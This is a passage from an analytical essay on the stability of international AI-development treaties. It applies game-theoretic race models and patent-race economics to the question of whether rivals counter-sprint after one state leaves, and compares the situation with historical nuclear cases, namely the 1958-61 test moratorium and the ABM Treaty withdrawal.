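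The conclusion is sensitive to that choice, as they acknowledge. If winning is worth 2 and the risk stays at 10%, the limit on P(W|D) falls to 0.56, so a state with slightly better than even odds of winning would defect. The model also shows why the leading state is the most likely to leave. At the suggested values, a state with an 80% chance of winning would defect. It would stay only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at above about 17%, or if the weaker side offered concessions that made the treaty worth more to it.

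At some level of danger, defection never pays, however good the odds of winning. P(W|D) can be at most 1, so this happens when U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is no more than 1. Rearranged, the condition is

P(doom) ≥ 1 − 1/U(W)

With U(W) at 1.5, the danger level is 1 − 1/U(W), or one third. Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1/U(W), which would be two thirds, but their own inequality doesn't support this. The two expressions agree only when winning is worth exactly 2, and for higher values the printed one makes treaties look safer than they are. If winning is worth 3 and the risk is 40%, the printed threshold is one third, which implies that the treaty is stable whatever a state's odds of winning. But a state with a 60% chance of winning would get 3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 1.08, by defecting, which is more than the 1 it would get by staying.

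Even the corrected threshold is too simple. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with an overwhelming lead could give up some of it to reduce the risk, so in practice a good enough chance of winning might tempt a state at any level of danger.

They then use the model to compare two kinds of treaty. In a verification-only treaty, the chips report how they have been used but don't block any work. In a hardware-enforced treaty, the chips block forbidden work. They conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable. Under verification, a state that discovers a violation can use its own chips without limits the same day, so the violator gains little by going first. Under hardware enforcement, a state that has secretly learned to unlock its chips may build a long lead while its rival is still trying to unlock its own.

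Verification alone leaves both sides with a compute overhang, so a breakdown could lead very quickly to a dangerous race. In the model, that danger makes defection less attractive because it raises P(doom). This is an uncomfortable way to stabilise a treaty, because the same overhang makes any collapse worse. Aarne and Petrie would also reverse their verdict if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, before anyone could respond, but they did not find that plausible in April 2025.

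### If the others might not follow

The model assumes that the other side always responds. Using a probability of response instead shows how much the treaty's stability depends on that assumption. The numbers here are illustrative, and only the 1.5 comes from Aarne and Petrie.

Let *q* be the chance that a capable rival answers an exit with a counter-sprint. If it does, the leaver has a 55% chance of winning and the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If nobody responds, the leaver's chance of winning is 90%, and the risk is 10% because it has less need to hurry. Leaving is then worth:

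- 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.66 if a rival follows;
- 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.215 if nobody does.

Leaving is worth 0.66*q* + 1.215(1 − *q*) on average, which exceeds the treaty's value of 1 when *q* is below about 0.39. With these numbers, the risk of a counter-sprint deters the leaver even if it is somewhat below one half. A very cautious government might leave only if it would gain no matter what the others did. It would stay in, because it would lose if anyone followed. Hart and Kurz also considered this test.

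A few capable rivals can together provide the necessary deterrence. If three rivals each had only a 20% chance of responding, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would respond would be 49%. In reality they would watch one another, which could raise or lower that chance.

The result again depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth 2 rather than 1.5, leaving is worthwhile unless the leaver puts the chance of a counter-sprint above about 84%. If winning is worth 1.2, leaving is never worthwhile, even unopposed. The calculations also assign a value of zero to leaving unopposed and failing to win. If the leaver could then return to the treaty's benefits, leaving would be worthwhile up to a *q* of about 0.47.

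### Whether following is in a state's interest

In Aarne and Petrie's model, losing to a rival is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A follower that would lose by holding back therefore does better to counter-sprint if that gives it any chance of winning, no matter how much danger the counter-sprint adds.

Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. Let *L* be the value of losing to the leaver without a catastrophe, somewhere between 0 (as bad as catastrophe) and 1 (as good as the treaty). To keep the sums short, suppose the leaver is sure to win if nobody races it, apart from a 10% risk of catastrophe. Holding is then worth 0.9*L*. If a counter-sprint raises the risk to 20% and succeeds with probability *w*, it is worth

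0.8 × (1.5*w* + (1 − *w*)*L*)

The remaining party should race only if that is larger than 0.9*L*:

| Follower's chance of winning if it races | It should race if losing is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.92 |
| 45% | any value up to 1 |

A close competitor, with a 45% chance of winning, races in every case here. Its chance is high enough to justify adding ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, even if losing would be quite tolerable. A state with a 10% chance races only if it expects to suffer a good deal under the winner. But if a counter-sprint raised the risk of catastrophe to 50%, the close competitor would also do better to hold whenever losing was worth more than 0.54.

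A state's threshold in Granovetter's model would depend on its chance of winning a race and how much it fears losing one. After an American exit, China would probably follow, because it would have a good chance of catching up and much to fear from defeat. Britain or Japan would have little chance of winning and might not regard American dominance as a disaster. They could still want to leave the treaty to share in the American effort, which would be an exit without a counter-sprint. After a Chinese exit, the same two governments would have more to fear from defeat, and might support an American counter-sprint with their resources rather than start their own. On this reasoning, a race among all the members is less likely than a race between the strongest two, with several others choosing sides.

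Assuming that defeat is tolerable makes the remaining parties less likely to follow the first state out of the treaty, but it also makes that state more likely to leave, because failure is less bad and the threat of a counter-sprint is weaker. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0 and Aarne and Petrie's other numbers stay the same, the chance of winning above which the first state would defect drops from 0.74 to about 0.61.

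### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states that understood a race to superintelligence would not want to start one. They say the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other does too. Game theorists also call a trust dilemma a stag hunt, and Aarne and Petrie's model is one whenever their stability condition holds. Many advocates of racing instead treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

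In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They rate racing alone at only 2 because they see three dangers in it. A rival might go to war to stop the project, the developers might lose control of their system, and if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

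With these payoffs, a state needs little trust in its rival to prefer restraint. If it thinks the rival will hold with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better once *p* exceeds one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspection could be far from perfect and still work. However, the numbers only illustrate the ranking of outcomes. If racing alone were worth 9, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but a state would need to believe that its rival was more likely than not to hold.

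They are also more hopeful about inspecting superintelligence projects than Vaynman and Volpe are about inspecting AI in general. They argue that such a project would need huge data centres that other states could see from space, and that governments could keep these separate from military computing so that inspectors learned few secrets. They accept that this would change if developers could spread a training run over many small sites or needed much less computation.

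The trust dilemma makes a first exit less likely, since no state wants to race alone. But once a state has left and begun to sprint, its rival gets a payoff of 1 by racing and 0 by holding, so it races too. This response again depends on treating defeat as the worst possible outcome, which Katzke and Futerman do by assuming that states put their own survival first and rate domination by an enemy as equal to extinction.

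In their example, a state with these priorities chooses to race. The United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, leading to either Chinese dominance or a loss of control. Since it considers these outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. A modest change in either belief would reverse the decision. If American intelligence agencies put the Chinese risk at 8%, or if Washington considered Chinese dominance much less bad than extinction, the United States would do better to wait.

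The most serious objection is that states may misjudge the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are rational and well informed because the people they are arguing against, who call for a race, assume the same. That is fair in an argument with those people, but a real treaty would have to hold even if governments were badly informed or disagreed about the facts.

Under Aarne and Petrie's inequality, two states with different beliefs can need different odds of winning before they defect. If state B thinks a race would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe and values winning at 1.5, it will not defect unless it is at least 95% sure of victory. If state A puts the risk at 5% and values winning at 2, its threshold is 53%. B is in a trust dilemma, but A is not if it thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. Better information about the danger might change A's mind, but inspection would not,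 because it could only show that B is still keeping to the treaty's limits, and A already expects to gain by leaving while B does so.

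## Models of who leads and how safely when everyone races

If a state leaves the treaty and at least one capable rival begins a counter-sprint, their relative speed mostly determines whether the counter-sprint erases the leaver's lead. Theorists disagree about whether it also makes the racers careless, usually because they make different assumptions about luck, time and what the loser suffers.

### How long a head start lasts

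Since matching the leaver's speed only freezes the lead, a rival has to go faster to draw level. If it starts *d* months late, and the leaver moves at *v* times its speed, it draws level

*v* × *d* / (1 − *v*)

months after it starts.

Suppose a weaker state leaves the treaty and works at half the speed of its strongest rival, which takes seven months to respond. The rival then needs another seven months to catch up, because the leaver starts with a lead equal to three and a half months of the rival's work and keeps making progress. A rival that is only slightly faster needs much longer to make up the same delay. If the leaver worked at three quarters of the rival's speed, it would stay ahead for 21 months after the rival started, and at nine tenths, it would stay ahead for more than five years.

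If the stronger state leaves and its rival works at half its speed, again starting seven months late, the rival would at first need 14 months to reach the leaver's current level. Seven months later, with both states sprinting, it would need 21 months to reach the leaver's new level, so the lead would have grown by half. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the state with the best odds of winning is the most likely to leave, so the most likely leaver is also the one a counter-sprint is least likely to catch.

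Copying can help a trailing rival narrow the gap. Suppose the rival moves at the leaver's speed and also closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month by imitating published methods, hiring the leaver's engineers or stealing its code. A seven-month lead would halve in about six and a half months and fall below one month after about a year and a half. But copying alone would never put the rival in front, because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

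A treaty can also shorten leads before anyone leaves. If A is a year ahead of B when a cap stops A, B can keep going until it reaches the same cap, and after a year their best models are level. But the cap doesn't remove differences in chips and engineers, so if A was ahead because it was faster, it will pull away again once the limits end.

### Progress that speeds itself up

These calculations assume steady speeds, which may be wrong for AI that does AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and concludes from preliminary evidence that better software alone could cause one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a belief that often goes with this prospect. On this view, once AI systems do the research, any gap in capability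 can only grow, so the first state to reach that point can turn a small lead into an insurmountable one.

A leader's advantage in capability can grow while its lead in months stays constant or even shrinks. The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) can separate the two. It follows AI laboratories from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Over that period, the same computing power becomes ten times as productive in research. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. With these illustrative numbers, getting from the first point to the second takes 18 months, and the second half of that progress takes only about three.

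If two states with equal chips follow this path and one starts four months late, the late starter is 6 points behind on a 100-point scale when it starts and 36 points behind when the leader finishes. It still finishes only a month and a half after the leader, because it reaches each stage later, when it has more chips than the leader had at that stage. With half the leader's chips, it would finish about five months after the leader.

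So acceleration makes each month of a lead more valuable but doesn't necessarily lengthen the lead. The doctrine is right if six weeks with the better AI is long enough to cripple a rival's project or win a lasting military advantage. Otherwise, the rival reaches the same capability six weeks later. The lead grows longer only if the leader gains something its rival lacks, such as a faster-growing supply of chips.

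Suppose a treaty created a compute overhang by stopping this research for two years while both states kept adding chips at the same rate. Under Gan's formula, research would then restart at four times its old speed and finish in six and a half months instead of 18. A rival that started four months late would be only about a fifth of the way through when the leader finished, compared with nearly two thirds without the pause. Such a treaty could bring its members level and still leave a state that later responded slowly much further behind.

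### Whether a follower races at all

A state that is behind may decide not to try to catch up. Economists have studied a similar decision in patent races, in which several firms pay for research and only the first to finish gets the patent.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can be enough to make the follower give up. In their first example, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm alone would expect a profit, but two firms that both raced to the end would expect losses. The firm that started earlier is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. After that it won't quit, so its rival would lose money by continuing. Both firms can foresee this, so the later one drops out immediately, even if its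 chance of winning was almost as good.

This argument fails once the follower can leapfrog, or jump into the lead. If the research has several stages, the follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader does. Secrecy can also let the follower leapfrog. In the third example of Fudenberg and colleagues, firms can advance one or two steps in each period. Each firm knows all of the other's earlier moves but has to choose its next move without seeing the other's move in the same period. Firms that are level go as fast as they can, and a firm two or more steps behind drops out.

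In a patent race, a firm one step behind sometimes gambles on catching up. Suppose the patent is worth 10, a single step costs 0.8 and a double step costs 2. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two, so the follower can tie if it takes a double step while the leader takes a single one. Each firm would do worse if the other could predict its move, so both randomize. The leader takes a single step 40% of the time and a double step otherwise, while the follower gives up 76% of the time. As the information lag shrinks towards zero, the follower always gives up.

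A middle power with few chips might well behave like this after an exit. The result applies less easily to the United States and China. A state can hide a sprint more easily than a firm can hide its progress in a patent race with instant monitoring, and a new method could let the follower leapfrog the leader. More importantly, the firms in the model lose nothing further by quitting, while a state that quits may be left unable to resist the winner. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that a head start can't preempt anyone if racing is worthwhile for both sides whatever the other does.

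In other models the follower stays in the race but eases off. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race. If states behave this way, the race after a treaty breaks down will be most intense when the treaty has brought its members level.

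Laboratory tests give this theory mixed support. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), pairs of people played such races, and players invested most when they were level and least when they were behind. But in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002), an earlier test of Harris and Vickers's model, leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind, and followers didn't give up as the gap widened. A government that expects a falling-behind rival to give up could therefore be badly wrong.

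### A model of racing and safety

In patent races the losers only waste money. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, added a danger that everyone shares. Their model has few parts:

- *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
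- The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins the race.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The enmity *e* runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number *μ* sets how much skill counts relative to risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If *μ* is 5, differences in skill usually matter much more than that, but if *μ* is 0.5, a reckless team can beat a more skilled one.

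Start with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than watching a rival win. The cost is a higher risk of disaster, by ε, in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

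*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or complete safety if that number is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose *s* = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Three teams choose 1/3 and five choose 1/5, so the risk rises to 67% and then 80%. In a larger field each team is less likely to win in any case, and so it has less reason to worry about what would happen if it won carelessly.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Skilled teams therefore take fewer risks than weak ones.

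The case where every team's capability is public gives the clearest formal version of the idea that a larger lead allows more caution. Only the capability gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The best team always wins, with a safety level of Δ/*e*, where *e* is enmity, because that is the most caution it can take without letting the second team overtake it. If enmity is 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a counter-sprint halves the gap, its safety level falls to 0.25.

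The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Skill *μ* and enmity *e* | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| | 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| | 3 | 0% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

Higher enmity never lowers the risk, and giving skill more weight never raises it. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but the lower half of the table has two exceptions. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and *en* is no more than *μ*, all the teams are completely safe, and adding another changes nothing unless it pushes *en* above *μ*.

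The other exception arises when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams race. Adding a third team lowers the risk if *μ* is above about 2.7 at an enmity of 0.5, or above about 5.1 at full enmity.

Knowledge of capabilities has a less consistent effect. The risk is never highest when teams know no one's capability, but it can be lower when they know everyone's than when they know only their own. With two teams, *μ* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own. Inspectors who reveal each state's progress may therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the states are and how much skill matters.

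All of this depends on the strong assumptions that each team chooses its safety level once, that the best score always wins, and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

### When the leader might lose anyway

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the same model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. With two states, the probability that the one with the better score wins depends on the size of its lead and on what they call decisiveness. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99% of the time when it is 10.

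More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to change who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the path to a bomb was much clearer, and the United States was spending heavily and putting speed first. By the same logic, an AI sprint that mostly needed more chips for a known method would be more dangerous than one that still needed a new idea.

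The effect of knowing rivals' capabilities also depends on how decisive the race is. States may feel less pressure if they learn they are far apart, but may drop their precautions if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is the more dangerous condition only in highly decisive races. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore depends partly on their assumption that the best score always wins.

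The loser's project may be dangerous too, since both states will test systems during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it chooses less of it. If the two states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, a state that doesn't know its capability chooses a safety level 45% lower than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. The exception is when luck counts for so much that the state would choose complete safety anyway.

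*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the race and reaches a different result. In its model, two states gradually learn how a technology works, and in each period a state can wait or try to use it. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster, and after enough learning the danger disappears. Waiting is therefore valuable unless the other side succeeds first.

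In Stafford and colleagues' model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state that is level with its rival can use a version of the technology it understands well and still have a fair chance of winning. A state that has fallen behind may be able to win only by using its best technology before it knows how to control it. The laggard takes this gamble if its enmity towards the leader, multiplied by the chance that its cruder technology will decide the race, is large enough. The leader may then take more risks too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If either factor is small, the laggard waits, and the danger rises only when it catches up.

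By this account, Britain would be unlikely to cut corners on safety to keep up with an American sprint, but a bitter rival with capable laboratories might. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports consistent evidence from an experiment in which participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, differs from the model by Armstrong and colleagues on whether a laggard can still win. When capabilities are public in Armstrong's model, the second-best team can't win, so the danger comes from a leader who knows the second team is close behind. In Stafford's model, the laggard has a chance of winning in every period, so it has a reason to take risks. A late counter-sprinter with a good chance of a breakthrough is more like the laggard in Stafford's model.

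Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can raise the overall risk. In one of their low-enmity examples, both states always use the most powerful version if each use has less than a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above 20%, they hold back and the race is safer overall. A safety advance that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore do harm, although one that cut it to near zero would help.

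### Whether greater danger slows a race

One might expect a sufficiently terrible risk to make any government stop. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two states are close to deploying an AI that would give the first to deploy it a prize *V* with probability *π* and otherwise ruin both, at a cost of *D* each. Deploying costs *I*, and the state that comes second gets nothing. The payoffs are:

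- for the state that deploys, *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*;
- for the state that waits while its rival deploys, −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The term for ruin is the same in both, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state deploys whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. If *π* is one half, *I* is 1 and *D* is 20, a state deploys once *V* is above 2, although deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* is above 22. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 100, the region runs from 2 to 102.

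The cancellation depends on one assumption, that the rival will certainly deploy if the first state doesn't. Suppose instead that it does so with probability *r*, and that nothing happens if both wait. The prize must then exceed

(*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

before deploying beats waiting. With *r* at 80%, that is 6 when *D* is 20 and 22 when *D* is 100, so the size of the disaster matters again. Tan's result describes the last stage of a race in which neither side expects any restraint from the other. It is less convincing for the months after an exit, when a rival's choice is still open.

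Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can speed up, pause and resume at any time, and each can see what the other does. Danger grows as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, only a slower pace is an equilibrium, and in between either can happen. For instance, suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety research advances at half the racing speed. Both firms then do better going slowly together once the risk of disaster exceeds 5% a year.

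Fear sustains restraint in this model because both firms keep earning as long as there is no disaster, and because a firm that pauses can start again if its rival doesn't pause. In Tan's model, by contrast, states get one chance at a single prize. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. They think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

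### One sprint or several

In Gan's model, three laboratories that race get through the period of rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. When only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly. So a remaining party that keeps to the treaty's limits, hoping its example will slow the racers, would get much less safety than the treaty provided.

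Extra time helps in Gan's model mainly because safety research continues and makes each later stage less dangerous. If all the danger came from having powerful AI in use, and the risk per year didn't depend on how capable the AI was, going slower would only prolong the exposure.

A single sprinter fits none of these races exactly. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no rival would have no reason to drop any precaution, so it would be completely safe. But this assumes that the team understands the danger and doesn't mind waiting. A government with time for caution might still want results before an election, or its scientists might underestimate the risk.

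A second state joining the sprint could lower the risk of disaster if it were much more careful than the first. Suppose the state that left the treaty would cause a disaster 30% of the time if it sprinted alone, its rival would do so 10% of the time, and each wins half of their races. If only the winner's system is dangerous and competition doesn't change how either state behaves, the overall risk falls to 20%. If competition adds ten percentage points to each state's risk, the overall risk returns to 30%, and any larger increase makes two sprints riskier than one.

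The calculation becomes much less favourable if losing projects can also cause disasters. If a lone sprint carries a 20% risk of disaster, two independent sprints carry the same combined risk only if each has a risk of about 10.6%. Both states would therefore have to be roughly twice as cautious as a state sprinting alone, and most models of competition predict less caution than that. Several simultaneous sprints are thus usually, though not always, more dangerous than one.

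How a lone sprinter behaves also depends on whether it knows that it is alone. Tan argues that a leader with reliable proof that its rival can't deploy soon could stop worrying about preemption and take the danger seriously again. A state that has just left a treaty seldom has such proof. It knows that its rivals have reason to follow and that their first preparations may be invisible, so it may hurry as if a counter-sprint had already begun. The remaining parties could reduce that pressure by letting inspectors confirm that they are still keeping to the treaty, but the leaver would then also know that its head start was growing. Tan expects the worry about preemption to return as deployment nears, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out its own unsafe system first.

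## Two-party arms agreements and the build-ups that followed their end

Four agreements between nuclear powers offer some evidence of whether rivals build up their arms after a restraint ends, how soon they do so and how far they go. These cases can't show an exit cascade, because a two-party treaty ends when either side leaves.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The closest historical case to a prepared sprint involved an informal promise among three states. In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three hurried through some last tests, and the pause began in early November. Their negotiators then spent years in Geneva trying to write a permanent ban, but they could not agree on inspections (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). At the end of 1959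 Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again after giving notice. A few days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the West did.

Khrushchev decided to break that promise in July 1961. At the Kremlin meeting where he announced the decision, only the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected openly, arguing that new tests would teach the Soviet Union little and would damage international security, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. The Soviet Union announced the decision publicly at the end of August and set off the first explosion on 1 September. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official American history, counts 45 Soviet tests in 65 days. One of them was the test of the Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever exploded.

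President John F. Kennedy said in a March 1962 address that the Soviet Union had secretly prepared for many months while its diplomats negotiated (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). If so, its weapons laboratories were probably at work before Khrushchev made his decision.

Khrushchev expected other states to follow if the Soviet Union resumed testing. Kennedy recalled him saying in 1960 that if any nation broke the moratorium, others would be "forced to take the same road". He may also have thought the Americans were about to leave. In February 1961 the American military chiefs had urged Kennedy to resume testing if the talks failed, and by July a Gallup poll found more than two to one support for doing so. Ogle reports that Khrushchev told an American envoy that month that his scientists were pressing him to test, and that he had cheered them up by predicting that the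 United States would resume testing, which would free them to try their bomb. Khrushchev had reason to shift the blame, but his account fits the earlier argument that a state may leave first because it thinks the agreement is already failing.

#### The American reply

On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests that would need no new inspections. The Soviet Union tested again on the 4th and 5th, and Kennedy then ordered underground tests. The first took place in Nevada on 15 September, a response delay of two weeks.

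Kennedy's reasons were partly about appearances. In a conversation that Ogle reproduces, he complained that the tests and the new Berlin Wall made Khrushchev look tough, and said he couldn't sit back and do nothing. He said of his own decision, "I'm not saying that it was the right decision. Who the hell knows?" A remaining party may thus respond before it has worked out whether the state that left has gained anything.

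The United States could respond so quickly because it had never fully shut down its Nevada site. Tunnels and shafts dug there for other research could hold full-scale explosions, and the laboratories had kept experienced staff on related projects. In Ogle's history, the editors call this luck rather than planning, and think the United States would have been less ready if the Soviet Union had resumed testing a year or more earlier.

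Testing quickly still had drawbacks. An official told the laboratories that meeting the date of the first test mattered more than what they learned from it. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked what could be ready in two, four or six weeks, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission warned that rushed tests would use up scarce cable and delay later ones.

The United States took much longer to resume tests in the atmosphere. It had disbanded its organisation for overseas tests and largely dismantled its Pacific site, and it did not resume atmospheric tests until late April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet explosion. Kennedy was responsible for part of the delay, since he did not publicly order preparations until November or approve the series until March.

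The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives these totals:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 |

The Soviet figure for 1961 is higher than Ogle's, probably because later counts include small tests that the Americans had missed. The three states carried out 177 tests in 1962, about 50% more than in 1958, the busiest year before the pause. Britain tested nothing in 1961, let the United States use Christmas Island in the Pacific, and held its own two tests of 1962 at the American site in Nevada. Weaker allies might well play a similar supporting role after a state leaves an AI treaty.

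The Soviet exit clearly determined when the United States resumed testing, since Ogle found that the Americans had done very little physical preparation before it. It is less certain that the exit caused the tests themselves, because the talks were deadlocked, the pressure was growing, and Kennedy might have resumed testing within a year anyway.

#### What the Soviet Union gained

By the end of 1961, the Soviet Union had carried out 49 more tests than the United States since the pause ended. A year later, the difference had fallen to 32. But a test count is a poor measure of a lead, because some tests yield far more information than others.

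Kennedy said the autumn series had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. He worried more about what would follow, because Soviet scientists now had enough data for two or three years of work, and another series without an American reply might give them a decisive advantage. The Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group (1962), a panel of weapons scientists under the physicist Hans Bethe, called the Soviet designs highly sophisticated and was especially impressed by those between 1.5 and 5 megatons. It also found that the Soviet Union would need more tests to match American technology in some lighter weapons.

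By July 1963, after both sides had tested heavily, the CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963) judged the Soviet Union ahead in explosive power per unit of weight for very large bombs. It judged the two about equal from 2 to 10 megatons, with an American edge towards the lower end. A government review body, the NSAM 205 Committee (1963), had concluded in February that the latest Soviet advances in warheads below a megaton were of no major military significance. In August it reached a similar view of the small fission weapons the Soviet Union tested in 1962.

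The preparation therefore gave the Soviet Union real technical progress and a head start of some months in atmospheric testing. Its lasting advantage was mostly in very large bombs, and Kennedy pointed out that Soviet missiles did not seem able to carry the largest. These are all American judgements, and Kennedy had reason to sound both calm and alarmed. Still, they suggest that the American response kept the Soviet Union from turning its head start into a general lead.

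The Soviet Union was also not clearly ahead when it left. Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors would have found his country "in a relatively weak position". The Soviet Union may have left to catch up, unlike the state most likely to leave in Aarne and Petrie's model.

#### Caution and the return to restraint

One American test shows how a hurried programme can go wrong. Planners wanted to set off nuclear weapons high above the Pacific, and critics worried about the effect on the Van Allen belts, the zones of charged particles around the Earth. The physicist Conrad Longmire advised that any disturbance to the inner belt would be minor, if detectable at all. According to Ogle, officials kept one disputed shot in the plan apparently because Kennedy would not want to be seen as giving in to British scientists. In July 1962 the Starfish Prime test created an artificial radiation belt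 that lasted for years and crippled several satellites. Scientists might have made the same mistake in peacetime, but they would have had more time to find it and less reason to resist outside advice.

The race ended in August 1963, less than two years after the Soviet Union resumed testing, when the three states signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This partly supports Chander's hope that parties return to cooperation after a breakdown, but the new deal was weaker than the one they had left. Burr and Montford note that the treaty made underground tests routine and so helped both superpowers keep developing weapons.

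Kennedy had ruled out another moratorium without inspections, saying that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. Events after 1963 supported his view. To win support for the new treaty, his administration promised to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and it paid for special aircraft and regular rehearsals. Funding and interest then declined, and the programme had effectively ended by 1975. If a remaining party to an AI treaty planned to deter exits by staying ready to sprint, its readiness could fade in the same way, though chips in everyday use would be easier to maintain than an idle test site.

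### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only very small defences against long-range missiles. It was based on the idea that if one side built a shield, the other would build more missiles to get through it, a prediction that was tested when the United States left the treaty.

The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 June 2002. Russia responded the next day by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. START II had never come into force, so this response released Russia from a future obligation and did not require it to build anything.

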